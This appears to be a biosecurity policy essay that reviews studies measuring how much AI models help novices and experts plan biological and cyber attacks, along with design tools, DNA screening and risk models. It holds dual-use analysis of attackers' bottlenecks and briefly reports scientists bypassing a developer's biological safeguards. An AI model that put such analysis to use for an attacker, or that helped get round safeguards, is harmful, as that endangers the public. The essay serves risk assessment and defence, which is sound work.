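AI helps novices much more with questions they can answer at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult tasks, nearly all on biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several leading models from the first half of 2025 got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. Accuracy was therefore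 about three and a half times as high with the models. The study's headline figure, 4.16, is larger because it is a ratio of odds.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. This result may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

AI gave no benefit in one long design task, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group scored 53%. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the work of finding information, which is where AI would have helped. Other problems with the task, including missing instructions and some model refusals, make the result less certain. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding public knowledge, and anyone who already had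 the right paper would have gained less.

The largest trial that asked people to write a whole plan, which is harder than answering a question, found that AI had little effect in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, about 140 of whom worked on biology. Some used only the internet to write a plan for an imagined attack, some wrote one with the model, and some used the model to improve a plan they had already written. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

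AI counted as giving "material" uplift only if it raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale, with statistical significance, for both new and revised plans. It did so only for radiological weapons, and the developers later added safeguards that removed the effect. Because the test is strict, the result for biology doesn't exclude a smaller benefit. The scores are also opinions about plans that nobody could try out. For the biological plans written with AI, technical experts put the average chance of releasing the weapon as intended at 7%, while specialists in terrorism and security put it at 25%.

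### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for the gap between written and physical tasks is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. For example, a person may know which step comes next in an experiment but not notice that they are doing it badly.

Some observations from the two laboratory trials fit this explanation. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because a video can show how to do something. At Los Alamos, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

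However, tacit knowledge can't explain the whole gap. Growing cells was expected to depend heavily on it, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher, and AI helped most clearly on this task. The AI group did slightly worse than the internet group at assembling DNA, which also required choosing the right materials and analysing genetic sequences. The models often gave wrong answers here. A better model could correct those errors even if its users' manual skills stayed the same.

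Novices may also have been unable to use the information the models could provide. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one set of questions, the models scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. When novices with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, acting on a wrong answer can waste weeks.

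In the Active Site trial, participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, but those who uploaded more pictures did no better.

Models can also contribute to laboratory work in ways these trials would miss. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This figure measures the procedure rather than anyone's skill, so it doesn't measure uplift. But it suggests that a model may help people who can already do the work in ways that a beginner can't use.

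### Whether a stronger model, or several, helps more

Anthropic made the most direct comparison in 2025, when it tested how much two of its models helped people with written planning tasks. Gupta and colleagues report that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without AI, and people with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues note that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4.

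The best-system view predicts that the stronger model will help more, and it did. But the weaker model provided nearly half of the gain, which we would not expect if models below some level of capability were useless. Each group had only eight to ten people, so the difference between the models could be luck.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 written test in which 20 novices used either the company's own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, both of which anyone can download. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, although an outlier affected the results, and Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave material uplift. The gap may be due mostly to refusals rather than to differences in what the models know, since Beam refused or redirected 89% of harmful requests across the company's safety tests. If so, the result favours neither view.

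No trial has isolated the effect of using several models at once. Participants in the Active Site trial could use models from three companies side by side. OpenAI's models produced 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. The trial had no single-model group, and Hong and colleagues don't report results for each model separately. The Scale AI and SecureBio study has the same limitation. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through that study and made no significant difference, but only 11% of participants used it.

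The best hint that combining models helps comes from one set of very hard general questions in that study. Novices with several models got 28% right, while the best model alone got 21% and the average model 11%. However, some participants had found questions from this set posted online. The novices could also search the internet and think for themselves, so their higher score might not have come from using several models.

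About half of the novices with AI expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Answers in biology are harder to check than software flaws, so a novice may gain little from a second opinion that disagrees with the first. That possibility weakens the many-models view's argument that a variety of models adds to the risk.

### Missing experts, teams and current models

Nearly all the laboratory evidence is about novices, although people who hold the best-system view worry most about experts. Gupta and colleagues excluded experts, arguing that skilled people can already plan an attack without AI, so testing them would not show whether a model creates new attackers. That is a reasonable way to test for new attackers, but it does not show whether a model could help a trained team that lacks one essential piece of knowledge.

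The few trials that included experts used written tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was significant, but the judges did not consider any plan fully workable.

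Such ratios can't reliably rank models across trials. Opus 4.5, an older model, had a ratio of 1.97 in another Anthropic trial with biologists, compared with 1.7 from the Mythos Preview figures, but the tasks were different. The comparison group's score also limits the ratio. When that group scores 0.37 out of 1, no model can achieve a ratio above 2.7.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that specialists will gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while people from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. As of mid-2026, no published trial seems to have tested either group, or teams, in a laboratory. The think tank RAND tested 15 teams in 2023 and found no significant effect from AI (P = 0.64), but the teams only wrote plans, and the models they used are now more than three years old.

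Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and helped to run the Active Site trial, points out that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. Research closer to real weapons also needs stricter oversight.

Even a well-run trial tests models that are going out of date. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. Participants could use two of them, GPT-5 from early August and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. The results were published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them, rather than money.

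Because of this delay, the strongest models are always untested in the laboratory, which matters most if risk depends on the best system. If risk depends on many weaker models instead, the old results remain useful for longer, because models of that standard become cheap and widely available. If open-weight models lag in biology by about as much as they do in cybersecurity, which nobody has established, anyone can now download a model at least as capable as those in the trial. In that case, the trial's modest result is some reassurance about the cheapest models in use today, but not about the best ones.

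METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months and using quicker tests for models released in between. If a later trial finds a problem with a closed model, the developer can tighten the model's safeguards. METR accepts that this doesn't work for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models.

New laboratory trials are under way at Reflection AI. After learning the Active Site results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only slow change from repeating that trial with newer models. Their median prediction for the AI group was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

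### Why the result with novices settles neither view

The Active Site result has at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different about the next trial.

| Why AI helped novices so little | What should help them more |
|---|---|
| The models didn't know enough | A stronger model |
| The novices couldn't get the best out of the models | Training, or a better scaffold around the same models |
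| The work requires skill that comes only with practice | More time in the laboratory, or a skilled partner |

The result fits the best-system view if the models didn't know enough, because the models of 2025 may have been below the level that matters. It fits the many-models view if the novices used the models badly, because ordinary models would then become more dangerous as people learned to use them. If the obstacle was a lack of hands-on practice, the result is evidence against both views for this kind of attacker. The trial produced some evidence for all three explanations. For example, the models gave wrong answers about DNA, many participants never uploaded pictures, and videos were popular.

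A trial could separate them by giving one group an older open-weight model, another the best available model and a third the older model with thorough training. METR says that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place. The difficulty is recruiting enough participants. If one model gave a 7% success rate and another gave 14%, a trial would need about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly four times as many as Active Site had. Measuring progress on individual steps would need fewer people, but would be weaker evidence of who could finish the work.

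Trials of this kind would not measure how many people try. If 1,000 novices attempted the core tasks with only the internet, about 66 would succeed at the rate Active Site found. In Hong and colleagues' model, AI multiplies success at the core tasks by an estimated 1.32, with wide uncertainty, which would raise the number to about 87. But if AI instead encouraged another 1,000 people to try, without making anyone more skilled, about 132 of the 2,000 would succeed. Active Site paid its participants to attend, so its trial can't show whether AI has that effect. It also gave them a laboratory and materials, which most of the extra people would not have.

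## Specialised biological tools and the record of past weapons programmes

The laboratory trials are a poor guide to the danger from biological design tools, because they gave novices general models and asked them to repeat standard procedures, which required no new designs. Halstead argued in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024) that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots. On the many-models view, a general model combined with specialised tools is more dangerous than the best general model alone. That is true only if the tools can do something the best general model can't, and if attackers can operate them and turn the results into something physical.

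### What the tools do and who can get them

A biological design tool usually takes in a description of a molecule and produces either a design for a new molecule or a prediction. For example, a user might specify where on a protein a drug should attach, and the tool proposes a chain of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that should fold into a shape that fits. Other tools take in a genetic sequence and predict a trait, such as whether a virus resists a drug. The output is only a file, so someone still has to make the molecule and test whether it works.

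Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio commissioned, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general frontier models. Nearly half design proteins or small molecules. Universities built most of them, and most are small, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters. The largest training runs for biology models used about a hundredth of the computing power of frontier runs. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the amount and quality of biological data than on computing power. If so, the company that spends the most on computing is not guaranteed the lead here that it has in general AI, and there may be no single best tool to withhold.

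Most of the tools are easy to get. About 58% have public code for running them and 23% have public weights, while fewer than 4% are available only through a developer's servers. Only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards, including 95% of frontier language models and 1.4% of the rest. Epoch AI did not test whether the safeguards work. Many developers may have had little reason to add any, since a tool that only helps to find painkillers is unlikely to interest an attacker.

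A count of all the tools is therefore a poor measure of how many are dangerous. In 2025 RAND and Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined 57 of the most advanced ones. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the two organisations rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning each needed a closer look. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, eight of the 13 high-concern tools (61.5%) were fully open source. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that 82.5% of all 57 had at least one open component.

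RAND describes such assessments as mostly static and is building an observatory to rate new tools as they appear. Ratings also can't replace tests. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that researchers have built several tests of biological risk for general models but still lack basic measurements of what specialised models can do.

The most careful assessment of these tools' maturity, the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, dates from 2025. It considered three harmful uses (designing molecules such as toxins, making an existing pathogen more dangerous, and designing a new virus) and concluded that no tool then available could design a new virus capable of causing an epidemic. Later that year, researchers used a genome model to design working viruses that infect only bacteria. This is still far from designing a virus that could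 cause a human epidemic, but it shows how quickly such an assessment can go out of date.

### General models as operators of the tools, and as rivals to them

Many biological tools are awkward to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare the input, write some code and interpret technical results. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body of the leading AI developers, warns that general models could do much of this work for a beginner. They could also help a skilled team combine several tools into one process that few people could manage alone. In the brief's account, a general model that operates the tools could thus both widen access and increase the worst possible harm. Sandbrink had mostly linked these two effects to different kinds of model. The brief relies largely on expert opinion, and few of its claims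 are backed by measurements.

RAND researchers Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents built on seven general models could select biological tools and begin to operate them. This supports the claim that general models lower the expertise a user needs. The study doesn't show that combining a general model with a biological tool produces better designs than either alone, and the researchers recommend testing design ability next.

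General models may also make some specialised tools unnecessary. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, the model did well at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design work. Some developers restrict access to their tools, as Google DeepMind does with its protein designer AlphaProteo. These restrictions protect less if a general model can rebuild something similar from published research, although SecureBio's result doesn't show that one could rebuild AlphaProteo.

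In November 2026, OpenAI provided the most direct evidence on whether general models can replace specialised ones. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes a specialised model that OpenAI had earlier trained to design proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that its general models can now do such work with reasoning and code. The detailed figures below come from a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

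In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target. RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised tool, achieved 19% in its original paper. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

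Even a real difference of that size might matter little. If designs succeed independently, testing 20 of them gives a 90% chance of at least one success when the success rate is 10.9%, and a 99% chance when it is 19%. A laboratory that can test 20 designs would therefore probably get a working one from either system. The better system would also add little for someone who can't test any.

In the second experiment, the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise invaders. Of 182 new sequences for one kind of antibody, 70% attached to their targets, as did 66% of 272 fragments of antibodies used as medicines. The rates are probably higher because the starting proteins already worked.

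On MotifBench, a computer test in which models design proteins around a given feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed the internal model's result in a laboratory.

Specialised models still add something to the best general model OpenAI has released, at least in protein design. We can't tell how much, because the first experiment had no comparison group in which GPT-6.2 worked without them. If laboratory tests confirm the internal model's score, specialised tools may soon lose their advantage on this task, as Sandbrink thought possible. These results are only indirect evidence about weapons. Many medicines work by attaching to a target, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could make a disease more dangerous.

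Some scientists value the best general models enough to get around restrictions on using them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, says Anthropic reported in September that working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards, including restrictions on where people could use its models. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm. They could have used open-weight models and free design tools instead, so the incident is some evidence that those were not a full substitute.

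### Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and the Soviet programme

Past attempts to make biological weapons show what held people back before AI models existed, and so what a model would have had to supply. Three of these attempts are particularly well documented.

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious group, tried to make biological weapons in the first half of the 1990s. It had buildings, members with science degrees and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. As far as anyone knows, its biological attacks killed nobody. The group then killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with a chemical weapon. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former leading members for a study published in 2011 and found that the group's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the weapons work but distorted its judgement of whether the work was succeeding.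 The biological team was small and lacked practical experience.

A general model might have corrected some of Aum's mistakes, and it would not have needed to be the best available to contain more knowledge than the team had. This supports the view that risk depends on many weaker models. But a model could not have supplied the practical experience or made the leaders listen to unwelcome advice.

The anthrax letters posted to American news organisations and two senators in autumn 2001 were a much smaller effort. They killed five people and made 17 others ill. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the material came from. If the department was right, the attacker already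 had years of training, a suitable laboratory and authorised access to materials, so a model of any quality would have added little.

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme from the 1920s until the early 1990s, and secretly expanded it after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. In their 2012 history, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a network of military and supposedly civilian institutes with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 an accidental release from a military site killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. The programme had state money, specialists and decades to work in, but Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied why weapons programmes fail, argues that secrecy and rigid management held it back by keeping its scientists from learning from each other. By her account, moving work from one site to another required experienced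 people as well as written instructions, and still took years.

Experience and access to the right facilities explain the difference between the first two cases better than money does, since Aum had far more money than the lone scientist and achieved far less with biology. This fits the claim that a single hardest step stops most people, but the missing ability was partly manual skill and teamwork, which the best available model might not have supplied.

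Three cases can't support much more than that. Only two of these actors deliberately attacked anyone, and neither attack started an epidemic. Even if we count each attack as one independent attempt, two attempts without a catastrophe are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true catastrophe rate as high as 78% per attempt. The public record also omits programmes that stayed secret and groups that gave up early. All three cases predate today's AI models, so they can't show which of the old obstacles a model would remove now.

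### One success among many attempts

Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but a few are loaded. Even if one such group fails, another may succeed if many try.

This is especially true of contagious diseases. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the letters harmed only those who came into contact with the spores. It would take 400 attacks of that size to kill 2,000 people. But if each person with a contagious disease infects two others, and nothing slows the spread, the twentieth round of infection alone adds about a million cases. The harm can then be far out of proportion to the attacker's resources. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a fictional scenario from a 2025 exercise for senior leaders, in which an extremist group used AI to help engineer a disease that killed 60 million people.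 NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, invented the figures for discussion, not as a forecast.

Both rules therefore apply to biology. One successful release may be enough for a catastrophe, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of capable attempts, meaning those that could get through every stage. The table applies the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to two invented groups.

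| Change | Chance of at least one success: 10 expert teams, 1% each | Chance of at least one success: 10,000 novices, 0.001% each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Each attempt becomes twice as likely to succeed | 18% | 18% |
| Twice as many attempt it | 18% | 18% |
| A physical barrier stops half of all attempts | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| A physical barrier stops half of the experts and nine in ten novices | 4.9% | 1.0% |

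A better model that doubles everyone's chance of success is as dangerous here as a cheaper one that doubles the number of attempts. Design tools probably matter most in the expert column, because their users need a laboratory to use the results, but general models could affect both.

The novice column depends entirely on the success rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The historical cases and laboratory trials are too few to distinguish that rate from zero. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would all fail about 90% of the time.

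### Screening DNA orders and other physical barriers

The last two rows of the table suggest why many biosecurity specialists want barriers at the physical stage. Harvard's Belfer Center traces the risk to a combination of frontier models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing. Only manufacturing turns a design into a physical object, so a check at that stage can stop an attacker whichever model they used.

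Screening of DNA orders is the best-developed check of this kind. Some companies make synthetic DNA to order, and others sell benchtop machines that make it. A company that screens compares each order with sequences known to be dangerous and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Screening began as a voluntary practice. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes its gradual move towards law in the United States and similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards even without a treaty.

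On November 5, 2026, the White House published a national screening policy for synthetic DNA. According to the Congressional Research Service, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, who must check both the customer and the order. The US standards agency, NIST, will write the standards and the tests. These duties apply to suppliers and customers, but not necessarily to the developers of design tools. Similarly, a separate July policy on dangerous research covers plans to create dangerous organisms designed on a computer, but mostly does not cover purely computational work.

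The November policy covers only buyers with federal funding. NTI, which points out this gap in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, wants Congress to extend the rules to other buyers. An attacker is unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy protects the public mainly if suppliers that seek certification also screen customers without it.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and there would be enough secrecy that an attacker couldn't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Secrecy matters because, if 80% of suppliers screen perfectly, screening stops 80% of first orders when attackers have to choose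 a supplier blindly, but may stop none when they know which suppliers don't screen. Screening also makes repeated attempts riskier, because a supplier may call the police about a suspicious order.

Someone with the best design tools may be better able to get past this barrier than someone with ordinary ones. Most screening relies on lists of known threats, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that it is uneven across the industry and will probably miss AI-generated designs over time. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software catches some sequences that AI has altered, though developers will have to keep improving it. Checks on customers don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on recognising the sequence.

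Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports nine measures that RAND recommended in August. They include limits on access to materials, protection for biological tools and data, and better preparation for outbreaks, which RAND thinks could also deter attackers. Preparation works against any attacker, including those DNA screening does little to stop, such as a state with its own laboratories or an insider who already has what they need. Of the three historical cases, only Aum resembles the kind of outside group that screening might stop.

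Groups like Aum may also gain most from laboratory automation. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, argues that AI agents still struggle with hands-on laboratory work and unexpected problems, but are getting better at planning and at directing robots and software. It therefore treats a lone novice with a chatbot as a smaller concern than well-funded groups that can pair AI agents with automated equipment. Some automated laboratories already run experiments with little human involvement, and some accept work from outside customers. If such services spread, a lack of practical skill will become less of an obstacle, and the laboratories' operators will need to check customers as carefully as DNA suppliers do.

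## How the answer changes risk estimates and rules for releasing models

Checks on a DNA supplier's customers, a fix for a browser and a new vaccine all reduce risk, but in different ways. To compare such measures, it helps to write the expected number of successful attacks in a year as

expected successes = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose ten skilled groups each attempt one attack with a 10% chance of success, or 10,000 unskilled people each attempt one with a 0.01% chance. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, and the chance of at least one success is similar, at 65% for the skilled groups and 63% for the unskilled people. The two cases still call for different policies. If police stop five attackers, the expected number of successes falls by half in the first case but barely changes in the second.

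| Factor | What AI does to it | Measures that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Lets less skilled people try | Customer checks, withheld weights, police work |
| Attempts per attacker | Makes each attempt cheaper | Usage limits, account bans, quick detection |
| Chance of success | Supplies missing skills | Patching, network monitoring, model safeguards, DNA screening |

A full estimate also multiplies the result by the harm from each success. Backups and vaccines reduce that harm without stopping a single attack.

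The formula assumes that the chance of success stays the same however many people try. But defenders can lower it by learning from failed attacks. If they block the method after the first 100 attempts, the other 9,900 unskilled attackers fail, and the expected number of successes falls from 1 to 0.01. Attackers can also raise the chance of success by sharing a tool that works, as happened before WannaCry.

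Attackers who use the same model may also succeed or fail together. Suppose all 10,000 rely on one software flaw, and there is a 99% chance that defenders have already fixed it. If they haven't, each attacker has a 1% chance of success. Each attacker's overall chance is still 0.01%, and the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 1%, and if the flaw is still open, about 100 attackers succeed. When a single success would be a catastrophe, the simple calculation therefore greatly overstates the danger from attackers with shared weaknesses.

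### Estimates for cyberattacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published detailed, separate estimates of these factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. It makes these estimates for attackers with no AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

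They attribute a change in risk to each factor in proportion to the logarithm of that factor's change. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the chance of success, risk would rise eightfold. They would attribute a third of that increase to the number of attackers and two-thirds to the chance of success, because quadrupling is two doublings.

With the AI of 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for all the increases. AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because more attempts bring a greater risk of arrest and need more infrastructure. This is some evidence against the version of the many-models view that relies on easily repeated attempts, at least for attacks on live systems. In the scenario closest to a catastrophe, an attack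 on large infrastructure, the AI of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits but the imagined AI could, which is a bottleneck consistent with the best-system view.

However, human experts supplied few of these estimates. Nine experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the rest, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, which both assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times larger. Claude's probabilities were close to theirs, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The results are therefore least reliable on the factors that matter most to the many-models view. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact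 numbers. A reply below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's work, also accepts that the risk models treat all the factors as independent, although attackers might try more often once they found that an attack paid well.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the global cost of cybercrime if any customer could use it. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, and divides this among ten kinds of attack.

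Most of the increase in harm comes from extra attempts. For phishing, Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each. In their model, AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, causing $19.2 billion in extra harm. If only 10% of the extra attempts succeeded, they would still add $16 billion. The two least skilled of the model's five classes of attacker account for 73% of the added harm, and the two most skilled account for less than 1%.

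This result supports the many-models view less strongly than it appears to, because Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and describe the dominance of unskilled attackers as a modelling choice. They assume that nearly all the newcomers whom AI tempts into the most advanced attacks will fail, so those attacks add almost nothing to the estimate. They also count no benefit to defenders. For attacks on company networks, they use Mythos Preview's 60% success rate on The Last Ones, the simulated network. Multiplying the estimates for each stage of an attack, which they take from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, gives only 8%, and they do not resolve the discrepancy. Even if the estimate is right, most of the $68 billion would come from crimes far too small to be catastrophic individually.

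### Estimates for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biology but found too little evidence to produce a number. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, had relied more on judgement to separate the factors. Righetti considers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus, in a scenario where AI enables another 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus in a laboratory and also helps with planning an attack.

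| | Without this AI | With this AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 11 times |
| Graduates who would try each year, per million | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2 times |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | none |
| Chance of such an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 times |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 7 times |

The number of capable people changes most, as we would expect on the many-models view. The estimated chance of an epidemic rises less because Righetti thinks the newcomers are less likely than trained biologists to try to cause one. But if AI could also help identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic, expected deaths would rise further, to about 50,000 a year. That increase depends on what a model can do as well as how many people have it.

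These figures are very uncertain. With this AI, Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Eleven reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) gave somewhat lower estimates, in which the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. There is also no evidence yet that AI has had the effect Righetti describes. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices without it.

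Another survey measured estimates of the total risk without separating the factors. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

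Taken literally, the experts' forecast then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet in the separate survey that Parry and colleagues ran around the Active Site trial, the median estimate for a similar event was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after participants learned the results. The groups and questions differed, but forecasters seem to have been less alarmed by the actual test result than they had expected to be. A laboratory trial may persuade them more than that test did.

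Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median risk estimate rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success rate slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. We would expect this if about a third of the original risk rose in proportion to novices' success rate and the rest stayed the same. Much of the risk might well stay the same, because the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and some attackers are already experts.

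A single average can also hide large differences between attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate estimates for lone individuals, organised groups, insiders and states. Unlike a lone individual, an organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on information. A state may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a large improvement to a beginner's attempt.

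### The marginal-risk test

These estimates are about AI in general, but a developer has to decide whether to release one particular model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a test for the marginal risk of open-weight models. It has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
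2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous diseases without checking whether Wikipedia has the same information.

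They also applied the test to automated searches for software flaws, and in early 2024 found that the marginal risk was low because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3's success against six versions of Firefox makes that assumption much harder to defend, so the same test might well give a different result today.

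The test isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't provide a way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, such as scientific research and competition, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### What OpenAI found about gpt-oss

OpenAI used the same idea in August 2025 when deciding whether to release the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that testing only the released version is not enough, because attackers can train an open-weight model further. So they trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High level, and, in biology, with rival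 open-weight models.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's tests, and about equal on SecureBio's | Equal or worse on every test |
| Open-weight rivals | Generally the most capable, but often by little; 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests | Not compared |

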